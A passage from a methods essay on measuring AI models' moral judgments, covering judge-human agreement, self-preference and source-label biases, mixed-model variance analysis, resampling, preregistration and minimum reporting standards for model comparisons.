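A judge can rank answers in the same order as people but give them different scores, or give similar scores but rank the answers differently. To check their study of language effects, Li and colleagues compared the median rating from five models with the average rating from two co-authors on 40 cases, chosen to include many hard ones. The ratings covered several moral dimensions, each on a scale from −2 to +2.

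| Dimension | Correlation | Within one point |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.65 | 78% |
| Purity | 0.39 | 88% |
| Authority | 0.20 | 85% |
| Proportionality | 0.13 | 83% |

Care has the highest correlation between model and human scores but the lowest rate of near agreement. For proportionality, the models' scores were usually within a point of the human raters' but barely tracked which cases the raters scored higher, and agreement beyond chance (weighted kappa) was zero. As with the news-summary ratings, scores can be close without agreeing beyond chance when most of them are similar.

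The direction of a correlation between model and human ratings sometimes needs checking. *Attribute-Based Diagnosis of LLM Alignment With Hate Speech Annotations* reports that Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models tracked human ratings of explicit features such as insults, but that their ratings of respect, sentiment and hate speech ran opposite to the human ones. The models may have judged these qualities differently or applied the scale in reverse. Testing them on a few obvious cases, such as a plainly respectful comment, would help show which.

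A model can also match the majority's verdict without reflecting how divided people are. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) took 1,618 dilemmas from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They compared the share of commenters who found the behaviour acceptable with the share of a model's repeated answers that called it acceptable. For the best individual models, the two shares differed by an average of 25 percentage points. The gap was small when nearly all commenters agreed, but about 34 points for GPT models when commenters were almost evenly split.

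Any rater with a firm view would show this pattern. Someone who always gave the majority's verdict would be 10 points off when 90% of people agreed and 50 points off when they were evenly split. The result is good evidence that asking one model many times can't replace asking a varied group of people, but it doesn't show that the model is a worse moral judge than any one of them.

The models also gave less varied reasons. Their ten most common values made up 81.6% of the values they mentioned, while people's ten most common made up 35.2%. A few models would probably express a narrower range of values than thousands of commenters anyway, but the narrowness is still a problem if an evaluator wants a panel of judge models to represent the public.

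### Shared values or shared authorship

If model A judged the assisted-dying answers, it might favour any text that supported helping the patient, whoever wrote it. The usual estimates of self-preference would count this as A favouring its own text unless the reference judges shared A's view.

An evaluator can separate a preference for one's own text from a preference for a shared view by crossing author with stance. Several models and several people each write one argument for assisted dying and one against. The evaluator measures each judge's own stance separately, using balanced question forms, and then has every judge score all the texts without labels. A simple model of the scores is

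score = quality + γ × own + μ × shared view + noise

As before, "own" marks the judge's own texts. "Shared view" is 1 if the text argues for the judge's position and 0 otherwise. The invented scores below come from a judge that supports assisted dying.

| | Supports assisted dying | Opposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the judge | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| Written by others | 5.6 | 4.3 |

When texts are equally good, the judge adds 0.4 points if it wrote the text (γ) and 1.3 if it shares the text's view (μ). Suppose each author had written only what it believed, and half of the other authors opposed assisted dying. The judge's own text would have scored 6.0 and the others an average of 4.95. The evaluator would have reported a self-preference of 1.05 points, more than twice the true 0.4.

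The texts are hard to match in quality because a model may argue better for the side it favors, or hedge when arguing for the other. People on both sides of the issue should therefore rate the texts for accuracy and strength of argument, and the evaluator should keep only pairs in which both groups rate the two texts about equally.

Judges with opposing views provide a further check. Suppose the judge in the table scores the supporting texts 1.3 points above the opposing ones, and a judge that opposes assisted dying scores them 0.3 points higher. If both judges give the same bonus for a shared view, the supporting texts are 0.8 points better, and the bonus accounts for the other 0.5 points of the first judge's gap. The evaluator would need several judges on each side to check whether the bonuses are equal.

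It is unclear whether anyone has run the full test. Chiu et al. had experts argue for randomly assigned conclusions, which separates the stance of a human-written text from the identity of its author. They did not test whether a judge model favoured arguments it had written or arguments for its own view.

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and a Mistral model each write 50 statements on each of 24 political, social and health topics. All four models then rated how far they agreed with each of the 4,800 statements. Without source labels, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of rater and writer.

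On Taiwan's sovereignty, however, DeepSeek's agreement averaged 91.7% with its own statements and 56.3% with Grok's. Each model had chosen its own position, so the gap could come from who wrote the statements or from the positions they took. The positions seem the more likely cause, because DeepSeek's agreement with Mistral's statements was 86.6%. A general preference for one's own text also doesn't fit Grok's ratings on healthcare systems well, because Grok agreed less with its own statements than with any other model's. The ratings measured agreement, not quality, so they were partly meant to capture a preference for shared views.

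### Hiding the source

Blinding a rater means hiding who wrote the answer. To see how much the stated source affected ratings, Germani and Spitale had the models rate every statement again under different labels, which attributed it to a person, to a person from China, France or the United States, to an unnamed language model, or to one of the four models by name. The text stayed the same, so any systematic change in the ratings had to come from the label.

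Attributing statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. Agreement fell most in DeepSeek, itself a Chinese model, by about 6 points across all topics. On international politics, DeepSeek's agreement fell by 24 points and Grok's by 14. Agreement fell by 5 points or less in Mistral and o3-mini, and Mistral's fall was not statistically significant.

In one case, DeepSeek rated a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its explanation was that the statement conflicted with the One-China principle, which a Chinese person would be expected to support. Grok similarly rated a statement in favour of universal public healthcare 95% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from the USA".

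Germani and Spitale argue that the models seem to have treated people as sharing their government's position and judged the statement from that position, rather than expressing hostility to a nationality. The researchers selected the two cases as striking examples, but the averages also fit this explanation. Attributing statements to a Chinese author made no visible difference on environmental topics and slightly raised DeepSeek's agreement on the war in Gaza.

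A source label can therefore change the moral or political standard that a judge applies. In a comparison of American, Chinese and French models, naming the developers could bias the judge's ratings of some models more than others, even if the judge would have no preference among the unlabeled texts.

The effect of a label is also hard to predict from other studies. In the experiment by Chae and colleagues, all ten judges gave higher scores to work labelled as their own, but three of the four models here agreed less with statements labelled as theirs. Hiding the source is safer than estimating a correction for the label's effect.

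### When people rate moral reasoning

Researchers have also asked people to compare models' moral reasoning with that of other people. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) used advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times column "The Ethicist". *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) used answers from undergraduates.

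Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) report in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* that the raters in both studies did not know who had written the answers. Meincke and colleagues then tested the effect of authorship directly by showing people the same advice from GPT-4 and Appiah with the source hidden or disclosed.

| Study | Raters | Were authors identified? | Models | Result |
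|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aharoni and colleagues | 299 US adults | No | GPT-4 | Model rated above undergraduates |
| Dillion and colleagues | 900 people recruited online | No | GPT-4o | Model rated above Appiah on most qualities |
| Kilov and colleagues | 590 and 586 people recruited online | Both called "participants" | Six, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Depended on the scenarios |
| Meincke and colleagues | 212 people recruited online | No | GPT-4 | Model's advice chosen 53.7% of the time |
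| Meincke and colleagues | 211 people recruited online | Yes | GPT-4 | Model's advice chosen 46.8% of the time |

Disclosure lowered GPT-4's share by about 7 percentage points, from a narrow majority to a minority. All these models are old, so the results are weak evidence of how current models compare with people. The effect of disclosure may persist with newer models, because it depends on the raters' attitudes as well as the quality of the advice.

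The raters were mostly members of the public, whose standards might differ from those of specialists. In a pilot study, Meincke and colleagues also recruited 17 academics and clergy with expertise in ethics. Those who made direct comparisons chose GPT-4's advice 55.5% of the time, but there were too few of them to distinguish this from an even split.

Kilov and colleagues tested whether the way a scenario is written affects the comparison. Their first experiment used 12 published scenarios that made the moral issues obvious. Their second used 12 new ones that mixed the important facts with irrelevant details, such as the colour of a hospital room. Raters saw two answers at a time and chose which was better on each of five abilities.

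On the published scenarios, four of the six models did significantly better than members of the public at identifying what mattered morally. On the new scenarios, none did better, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did significantly worse. Claude's estimated chance of beating a member of the public on this ability fell from about 53% to 41%. Professional philosophers did no better than members of the public on any ability.

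Several features of the study make the reversal less certain. The researchers selected the best human answer to each scenario but used each model's first answer, which favoured the people in both experiments. GPT-4o, which had helped rewrite the new scenarios, was not among the models that fell significantly behind. Raters also agreed only a little more than they would have by chance. On average, 72–73% chose the more popular answer in a pair, while random choices by roughly 9 to 12 raters would produce an average majority of 61–64%.

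Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that style may also have influenced the ratings. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to Aharoni and colleagues, makes the same objection to their result. Meincke and colleagues reduced the problem by giving GPT-4 an example of Appiah's writing to imitate.

Raters' moral views may also influence their choices. Kilov and colleagues recorded their raters' religion but pooled all the choices, although one scenario concerned turning off a grandmother's life support and another a pregnant fifteen-year-old. Some raters may have preferred an answer because they agreed with its recommendation, even though the questions were about reasoning, and hiding who wrote the answer doesn't prevent this.

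### Three ways to treat disagreement

An evaluator can pool all the scores, report them separately by moral viewpoint, or judge the answers by a standard chosen in advance.

Pooling suits a decision that must serve a whole population, such as which model a public health service should offer to patients. If the panel represents the public, the average uses every rating and gives each view a weight that the evaluator can defend. The evaluator should still report the spread, because an average of 4.5 can come from a panel that agrees or one split between 3 and 6. Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, pool ratings from about 700 people more informatively, using a statistical model that includes the raters' disagreement instead of replacing it with the majority's label.

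Separating scores by viewpoint shows which raters prefer which model. In the assisted-dying example, model A leads by 3 points among raters who put the patient's choice first and trails by 3 among those who oppose intentional killing. The evaluator should group raters before they score anything, using their answers to separate questions. Grouping them by the scores they gave would produce groups that disagree even if the differences were random.

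Scoring each group separately requires more raters. If scores within a group have a standard deviation of 1.5, the 95% interval for the group's average is about ±1 point with ten raters and ±0.3 with 100. Asking one model to play people with different views is cheaper but unreliable. Selvaganapathy and Nasim, in *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, found that models with stronger safety training were more resistant to taking on political personas when classifying hate speech. Russo and colleagues found that models given demographic personas came no closer to the human distribution than the best models without personas.

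A stated moral standard works well when the evaluator has a specific use in mind. For example, a hospital might require advice to respect a competent patient's settled request wherever the law allows it. Raters can apply this standard whatever their own views, and critics can see exactly what they would have to reject to dispute the results. The drawback is that a model whose advice reflects a different but defensible view will automatically score worse.

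Someone also has to set the standard, and experts don't agree on one. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* discusses MedEthEx, an early system that learned from a medical ethicist's judgements. It could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so at best it reproduced the advice of the one who trained it. Likewise, a standard based on one expert can at best reflect that expert's views.

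For a general comparison of models, separate scores for each viewpoint are the best starting point. Readers can combine them using whatever weights they think fair, but can't recover them from a single average. If the evaluator also uses a stated standard, they should publish it before the ratings begin. Otherwise, an evaluator who had seen the assisted-dying scores could choose a standard that made either model win.

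## Combining the corrections in one comparison

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether model A is more willing than model B to break a rule to prevent harm. Both models read the same dilemmas and write what the person in each one should do. Raters then score each answer from −1 (firmly for keeping the rule) to +1 (firmly for breaking it).

### What to estimate

"More willing" is too vague to calculate, so the evaluator could define it as the average difference between A's and B's scores across everyday dilemmas of this kind, ordinary ways of asking about them, and competent raters. The evaluator should also fix the model versions, the reasoning settings and the dates of the test.

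*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes a model's accuracy on one benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Moral evaluators also have to choose how far their results should generalize. An evaluator who makes claims about a model's moral views should treat the dilemmas, question forms and raters as samples from larger sets, although a company that will only ever use one question form doesn't need to generalize to others.

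### Choosing the dilemmas, forms and raters

The evaluator chooses 20 dilemmas. In ten, breaking a rule would prevent an injury, and in the other ten it would stop someone being treated unfairly. Either people or a model from a third developer writes them.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, recommends keeping the test items that best separate the systems, because many items in ordinary benchmarks barely separate them. When comparing two models, this is safe only if the evaluator selects items using other models' answers. Keeping the dilemmas on which A and B had already disagreed would exaggerate their difference.

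The next step uses eight separately written questions, such as "What should she do?" and "Would she be wrong to tell?" For each dilemma, four describe the rule-breaking course first and four describe it second, which balances order as a flip pair does. Eight forms made by switching three features on and off would vary less. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), a study of measurements taken from inside models, used 36 prompts built by combining two sets of six features. Treating the prompts as independent gave a reliability of 0.629, but accounting for the combinations gave 0.257.

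Each target answers every dilemma once in every form, which gives 160 answers per target. Four raters, none of them from A's or B's developer, score all the answers in random order with the models' names removed. Even so, raters may interpret the same hedged recommendation differently.

The raters could instead see A's and B's answers side by side and say which favours breaking the rule more. Anand found that judge models disagreed much less about systems when they compared answers than when they scored them one at a time. However, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, and this advantage varied between systems. Raters would therefore need to see each pair in both orders. Comparisons also don't show where either model stands on the scale.

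The evaluator also decides before the test how to handle refusals. One option is to compare the models on the dilemmas both answered and report bounds for the rest. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) shows why such a rule matters. Three of the eight models in that study, including Claude, gave too few usable answers for the main analysis. Hung had decided in advance to name any excluded models and to treat the results as conditional on leaving them out.

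### The mixed model

One equation describes all the scores:

score = μ + target + dilemma + form + rater + (target × dilemma) + (target × form) + (target × rater) + noise

Here μ is the overall average. The dilemma, form and rater terms affect both targets equally, while the three interactions allow a dilemma, form or rater to affect one target more than the other. The target is a fixed effect because the evaluator cares about A and B in particular. The other terms are random effects, drawn from larger sets, so this is a mixed model. A fuller version adds a term for each answer, because four ratings of the same answer are not independent.

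Leaving out a term can make a comparison less precise. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six small models on 1,497 exam questions. The first analysis had a term for each subject but none for each question, and the standard error of a difference between two models was 0.0157. Adding the question term reduced it to 0.0130, because the analysis no longer counted differences in difficulty between questions as noise.

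### Different priorities with the same average

The target-by-dilemma term can contain a genuine moral difference. In this invented example, the models have the same average score.

| Breaking the rule would | Model A | Model B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent an injury | +0.6 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| Stop unfair treatment | −0.2 | +0.2 | −0.4 |
| Average | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0 |

Model A breaks rules to prevent injuries but not to stop unfairness, while Model B treats the two alike. Readers of a report that gave only the averages would conclude that the models agree.

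To check whether such a pattern is stable, the evaluator can calculate A − B for each dilemma with four of the forms, then with the other four, and compare the two sets of differences. Huang found that when a model ordered the dilemmas differently from the consensus, it generally did so consistently across rating forms.

The evaluator can test a predicted pattern by comparing the A − B gap in the two groups of dilemmas. If a form or rater raises A's scores by the same amount in both groups, the effect cancels in the comparison. The pattern could still come from accidental features of the stories, so each group needs several dilemmas with different settings.

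### The error in the difference

The evaluator subtracts B's average score from A's. Because both targets had the same dilemmas, forms and raters, μ and the three shared terms cancel, leaving the true difference plus the interactions and noise.

Each target has its own deviation on each dilemma, with variance σ²MD. Averaging over nD dilemmas reduces that variance to σ²MD/nD. In the same way, the form deviations contribute σ²MF/nF, the rater deviations σ²MR/nR, and the noise σ²E/N, where N is the number of answers scored per target. The errors of A and B are independent, so their variances add when the evaluator subtracts one average from the other. This doubles the total:

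variance of (A − B) = 2(σ²MD/nD + σ²MF/nF + σ²MR/nR + σ²E/N)

The standard error is the square root of this variance.

The calculation comes from generalizability theory, a method from educational testing. It first estimates how much each source contributes to the variance in scores, then predicts how precise other designs would be. It also distinguishes relative error from absolute error. In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, relative error includes only the interactions with the person being rated, while absolute error adds effects that are the same for everyone, such as a rater's strictness. Relative error is the one that matters for comparing A with B.

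*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* attributes 43.8% of the variance in one safety test to the choice of judge model. The analysis has no target-by-judge term, so it can't measure how much that choice would distort a comparison.

### Why repetition barely helps

Suppose the variances are 0.04 for target by dilemma, 0.02 for target by form, 0.01 for target by rater and 0.09 for noise. With 20 dilemmas, one form and one rater, the sum in the brackets is 0.002 + 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.0045 = 0.0365. Doubling it and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.27.

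| Design (20 dilemmas) | Answers per target | Ratings per target | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One form, one rater | 20 | 20 | 0.27 | ±0.53 |
| The same, with 100 repeats per dilemma | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.25 | ±0.50 |
| Two forms, two raters | 40 | 80 | 0.20 | ±0.38 |
| Eight forms, four raters | 160 | 640 | 0.12 | ±0.24 |

A hundred repeats almost eliminate the noise, but using a single form and a single rater still contributes 0.03 to the variance. Even with unlimited dilemmas and repeats, the standard error couldn't fall below √(2 × 0.03), or 0.245. The design with eight forms and four raters halves the error with less than a tenth as many answers.

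Anand found a similar limit in ordinary benchmarks. On MT-Bench, a test of general requests, a single current judge model could not produce scores that met the conventional reliability standard of 0.8, no matter how many questions it scored, but five judges and thirty questions were enough.

Repetition also makes the result look more certain than it is. An evaluator with one form and one rater cannot estimate σ²MF or σ²MR, so the software leaves them out of the standard error. It would report a standard error of about 0.11 without the repeats and 0.06 with them. The intervals labelled 95% would contain the true difference about 59% of the time without repeats and 38% with them. *Hidden Measurement Error* found the same pattern in simulations based on real chatbot comparisons. With one judge and one prompt, intervals labelled 95% were reasonably accurate at 100 comparisons per model but contained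 the true value only 78% of the time at 2,000.

The formula somewhat overstates how much repetition helps, because some of the "noise" may be a target's stable reaction to a particular dilemma in a particular form, which repeating the same prompt doesn't reduce. Hung tested for such reactions by asking models about 15 outcomes, such as being shut down, in five different ways. In the five models with enough usable answers, the combination of model, outcome and method accounted for 87.6% of the variance that distinguished one model's preferences from another's. Simulated data with no effect of method rarely gave more than 36.5%.

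Hung estimates that raising the reliability of a model's preferences from 0.35 to 0.80 would take about 38 methods. The methods differed greatly from one another and included forced choices and exchange rates, so eight wordings of a moral question would probably agree more closely. Those wordings would also support a narrower claim, because they leave out other ways of measuring the same view.

The variances in the table are invented, so an evaluator should estimate the real ones in a small pilot that crosses a few dilemmas, forms and raters. The pilot may show that a modest design is enough. In the safety test in *Hidden Measurement Error*, using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% but required nine times as many scores. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repeats cut it by only another 5% and required 120 times as many scores as the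 one-prompt, one-judge design.

An evaluator with money for extra runs should usually spend it on new answers rather than new ratings of old ones. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), the variance between a model's answers to the same prompt was 1.6 to 3.1 times the variance between repeated gradings of one answer. The evaluator should also check that each repeated request produces a new response. In Anand's study, the software initially returned a stored copy of the first response for 99.8% of repeated requests, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.

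### Biases that averaging leaves in place

Averaging reduces only the biases that vary across the sampled forms and raters. If all four raters placed A's answers 0.3 points too high, the standard error would still be 0.12, and the 95% interval would contain the true difference only about a third of the time. Adding raters with the same bias would narrow the interval without reducing the bias.

The evaluator therefore needs at least one check from outside the panel, such as careful readers' scores for a sample of both targets' answers. Likewise, if all eight forms mention the rule before the harm, averaging over them can't remove the effect of that order.

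### Resampling by dilemma

An evaluator can also estimate uncertainty by resampling. A program draws 20 dilemmas at random from the 20 in the test, allowing repeats, and recalculates A − B using all the answers to the dilemmas it drew. After a few thousand repetitions of this, the middle 95% of the results gives an interval for A − B.

The program has to resample whole dilemmas. In the design with 100 repeats, resampling individual answers would treat 2,000 answers to 20 dilemmas as 2,000 independent pieces of evidence, and would give a standard error of about 0.01, compared with 0.06 when resampling whole dilemmas. Huang resampled by dilemma for this reason.

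Resampling only the dilemmas leaves out uncertainty about forms and raters. The program could resample those too, but resampling works poorly with only four raters, so the mixed model is better for estimating this uncertainty.

### Registering the analysis

Before collecting any answers, the evaluator publishes a dated plan with the dilemmas, the forms, the instructions to raters, the refusal rule and the analysis program. The evaluator should test the program on simulated scores before publishing the plan, since this can reveal mistakes that would otherwise affect the result.

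Without a plan, an evaluator could run all eight forms and report only the one most favourable to A. With the variances above, this would give A an average lead of about 0.3 over a model with the same true average.

Registration also makes it harder to hide failed predictions. Sunkavalli predicted that correcting for severity would reverse the ranking of some judge models, and reported that no reversal was larger than chance could produce. Hung recorded the analysis rules in the study's own files before the main run, but notes that this is weaker than registering them publicly with a third party.

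The plan should also state the smallest difference that would matter in practice. Dubois and colleagues call the range of smaller differences a region of practical equivalence. In this example, the evaluator sets this region at −0.2 to +0.2.

### Reading the result

The table shows three possible outcomes of the full design.

| | A − B (95% interval) | Across forms | Across raters |
|---|---|---|---|
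| Consistent | +0.45 (0.21 to 0.69) | A leads in all eight | A leads with all four |
| Reversing | +0.05 (−0.31 to 0.41) | A leads by 0.45 in four and trails by 0.35 in four | Same pattern with all four |
| Uncertain | +0.15 (−0.09 to 0.39) | A leads in six | A leads with three |

The consistent result is good evidence that A is more willing to break rules in dilemmas like these, provided the outside checks found no shared bias.

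The reversal means the ranking depends on the question. The average of +0.05 describes neither set of forms, so the evaluator should report the two sets separately and look for what the four forms in each have in common. If the ranking reversed between raters instead, the evaluator would need to find out whether a rater favoured one target or the raters understood the scale differently.

A few reversals are normal even when the average difference is real. With the variances above, a true difference of 0.2 would come out negative in nearly one form in five, so at least one of the eight forms would probably show a reversal. A pattern across several forms is much stronger evidence than one exception.

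The uncertain result doesn't show that A and B agree, because the interval includes differences large enough to matter. We could conclude that the models are practically equivalent only if the whole interval lay between −0.2 and +0.2, which is impossible when its width is ±0.24. Doubling the numbers of dilemmas, forms and raters would narrow the interval to about ±0.17. The full design would detect a true difference of 0.24 only about half the time, and would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.34.

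### Ranking more than two models

With more targets, some pairs will appear to differ just by chance. Mandujano Reyes's data covered six models, which form 15 pairs. Five pairs differed significantly when tested one at a time, but only three still did after a correction for the number of tests.

Ranks can be uncertain even when scores look precise. If A scores 0.30 and B scores 0.25, and the standard error of their difference is 0.12, the probability that A truly ranks above B is about 66%. The evaluator can draw many plausible sets of scores from the fitted mixed model, rank the targets in each set, and report the range of ranks each target receives, which might be "second to fifth" instead of "third".

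*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, recommends reading its rankings as broad tiers because the uncertainty from its judge model alone is about as large as the typical gap between neighbouring models. *Hidden Measurement Error* reanalysed a leaderboard for coding agents whose published intervals separated 4 of 16 neighbouring pairs. After accounting for differences between the software setups that ran the models, it found that none of the 16 pairs was clearly separated.

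### A cheaper design

A design with two forms and two raters needs a quarter of the answers and an eighth of the ratings. In the example, it can detect a difference of 0.6 most of the time, and it makes a reasonable pilot.

A comparison with two forms and two raters can't establish much about the causes of a smaller gap. If A leads in one form and trails in the other, the evaluator can't tell whether one of the forms is unusual or the ranking often depends on the form. If the raters disagree about which target scores higher, there is no neutral third rater to help show which one is biased. Two values also give a very poor estimate of a variance, so the ±0.38 in the table is unreliable unless σ²MF and σ²MR come from an earlier study.

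With only one form and one rater, the evaluator can't detect either problem. They also can't tell a stable difference in priorities from a target's reaction to how that form words particular dilemmas. The result then applies only to that question and that rater.

### The minimum report

Published evaluations often leave out information readers need to check a comparison. In Anand's audit of papers that used judge models to compare systems, 91.2% named the judge, but only 45.8% reported any uncertainty, 19.8% reported whether the evaluation was repeated, and 15.9% controlled the order of the answers.

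A report of a moral comparison should include at least:

- the quantity estimated and the smallest difference that matters
- the exact versions, settings and test dates of the targets and judge models
- the dilemmas, forms and scoring instructions, and who wrote them
- the numbers of dilemmas, forms, raters, answers and repeats
- refusals and unreadable answers for each target
- A − B with its interval, and separately by dilemma, form and rater
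- the estimated variances, and which sources of error the interval leaves out
- the registered plan and every departure from it
- the individual scores, so that others can fit a different model
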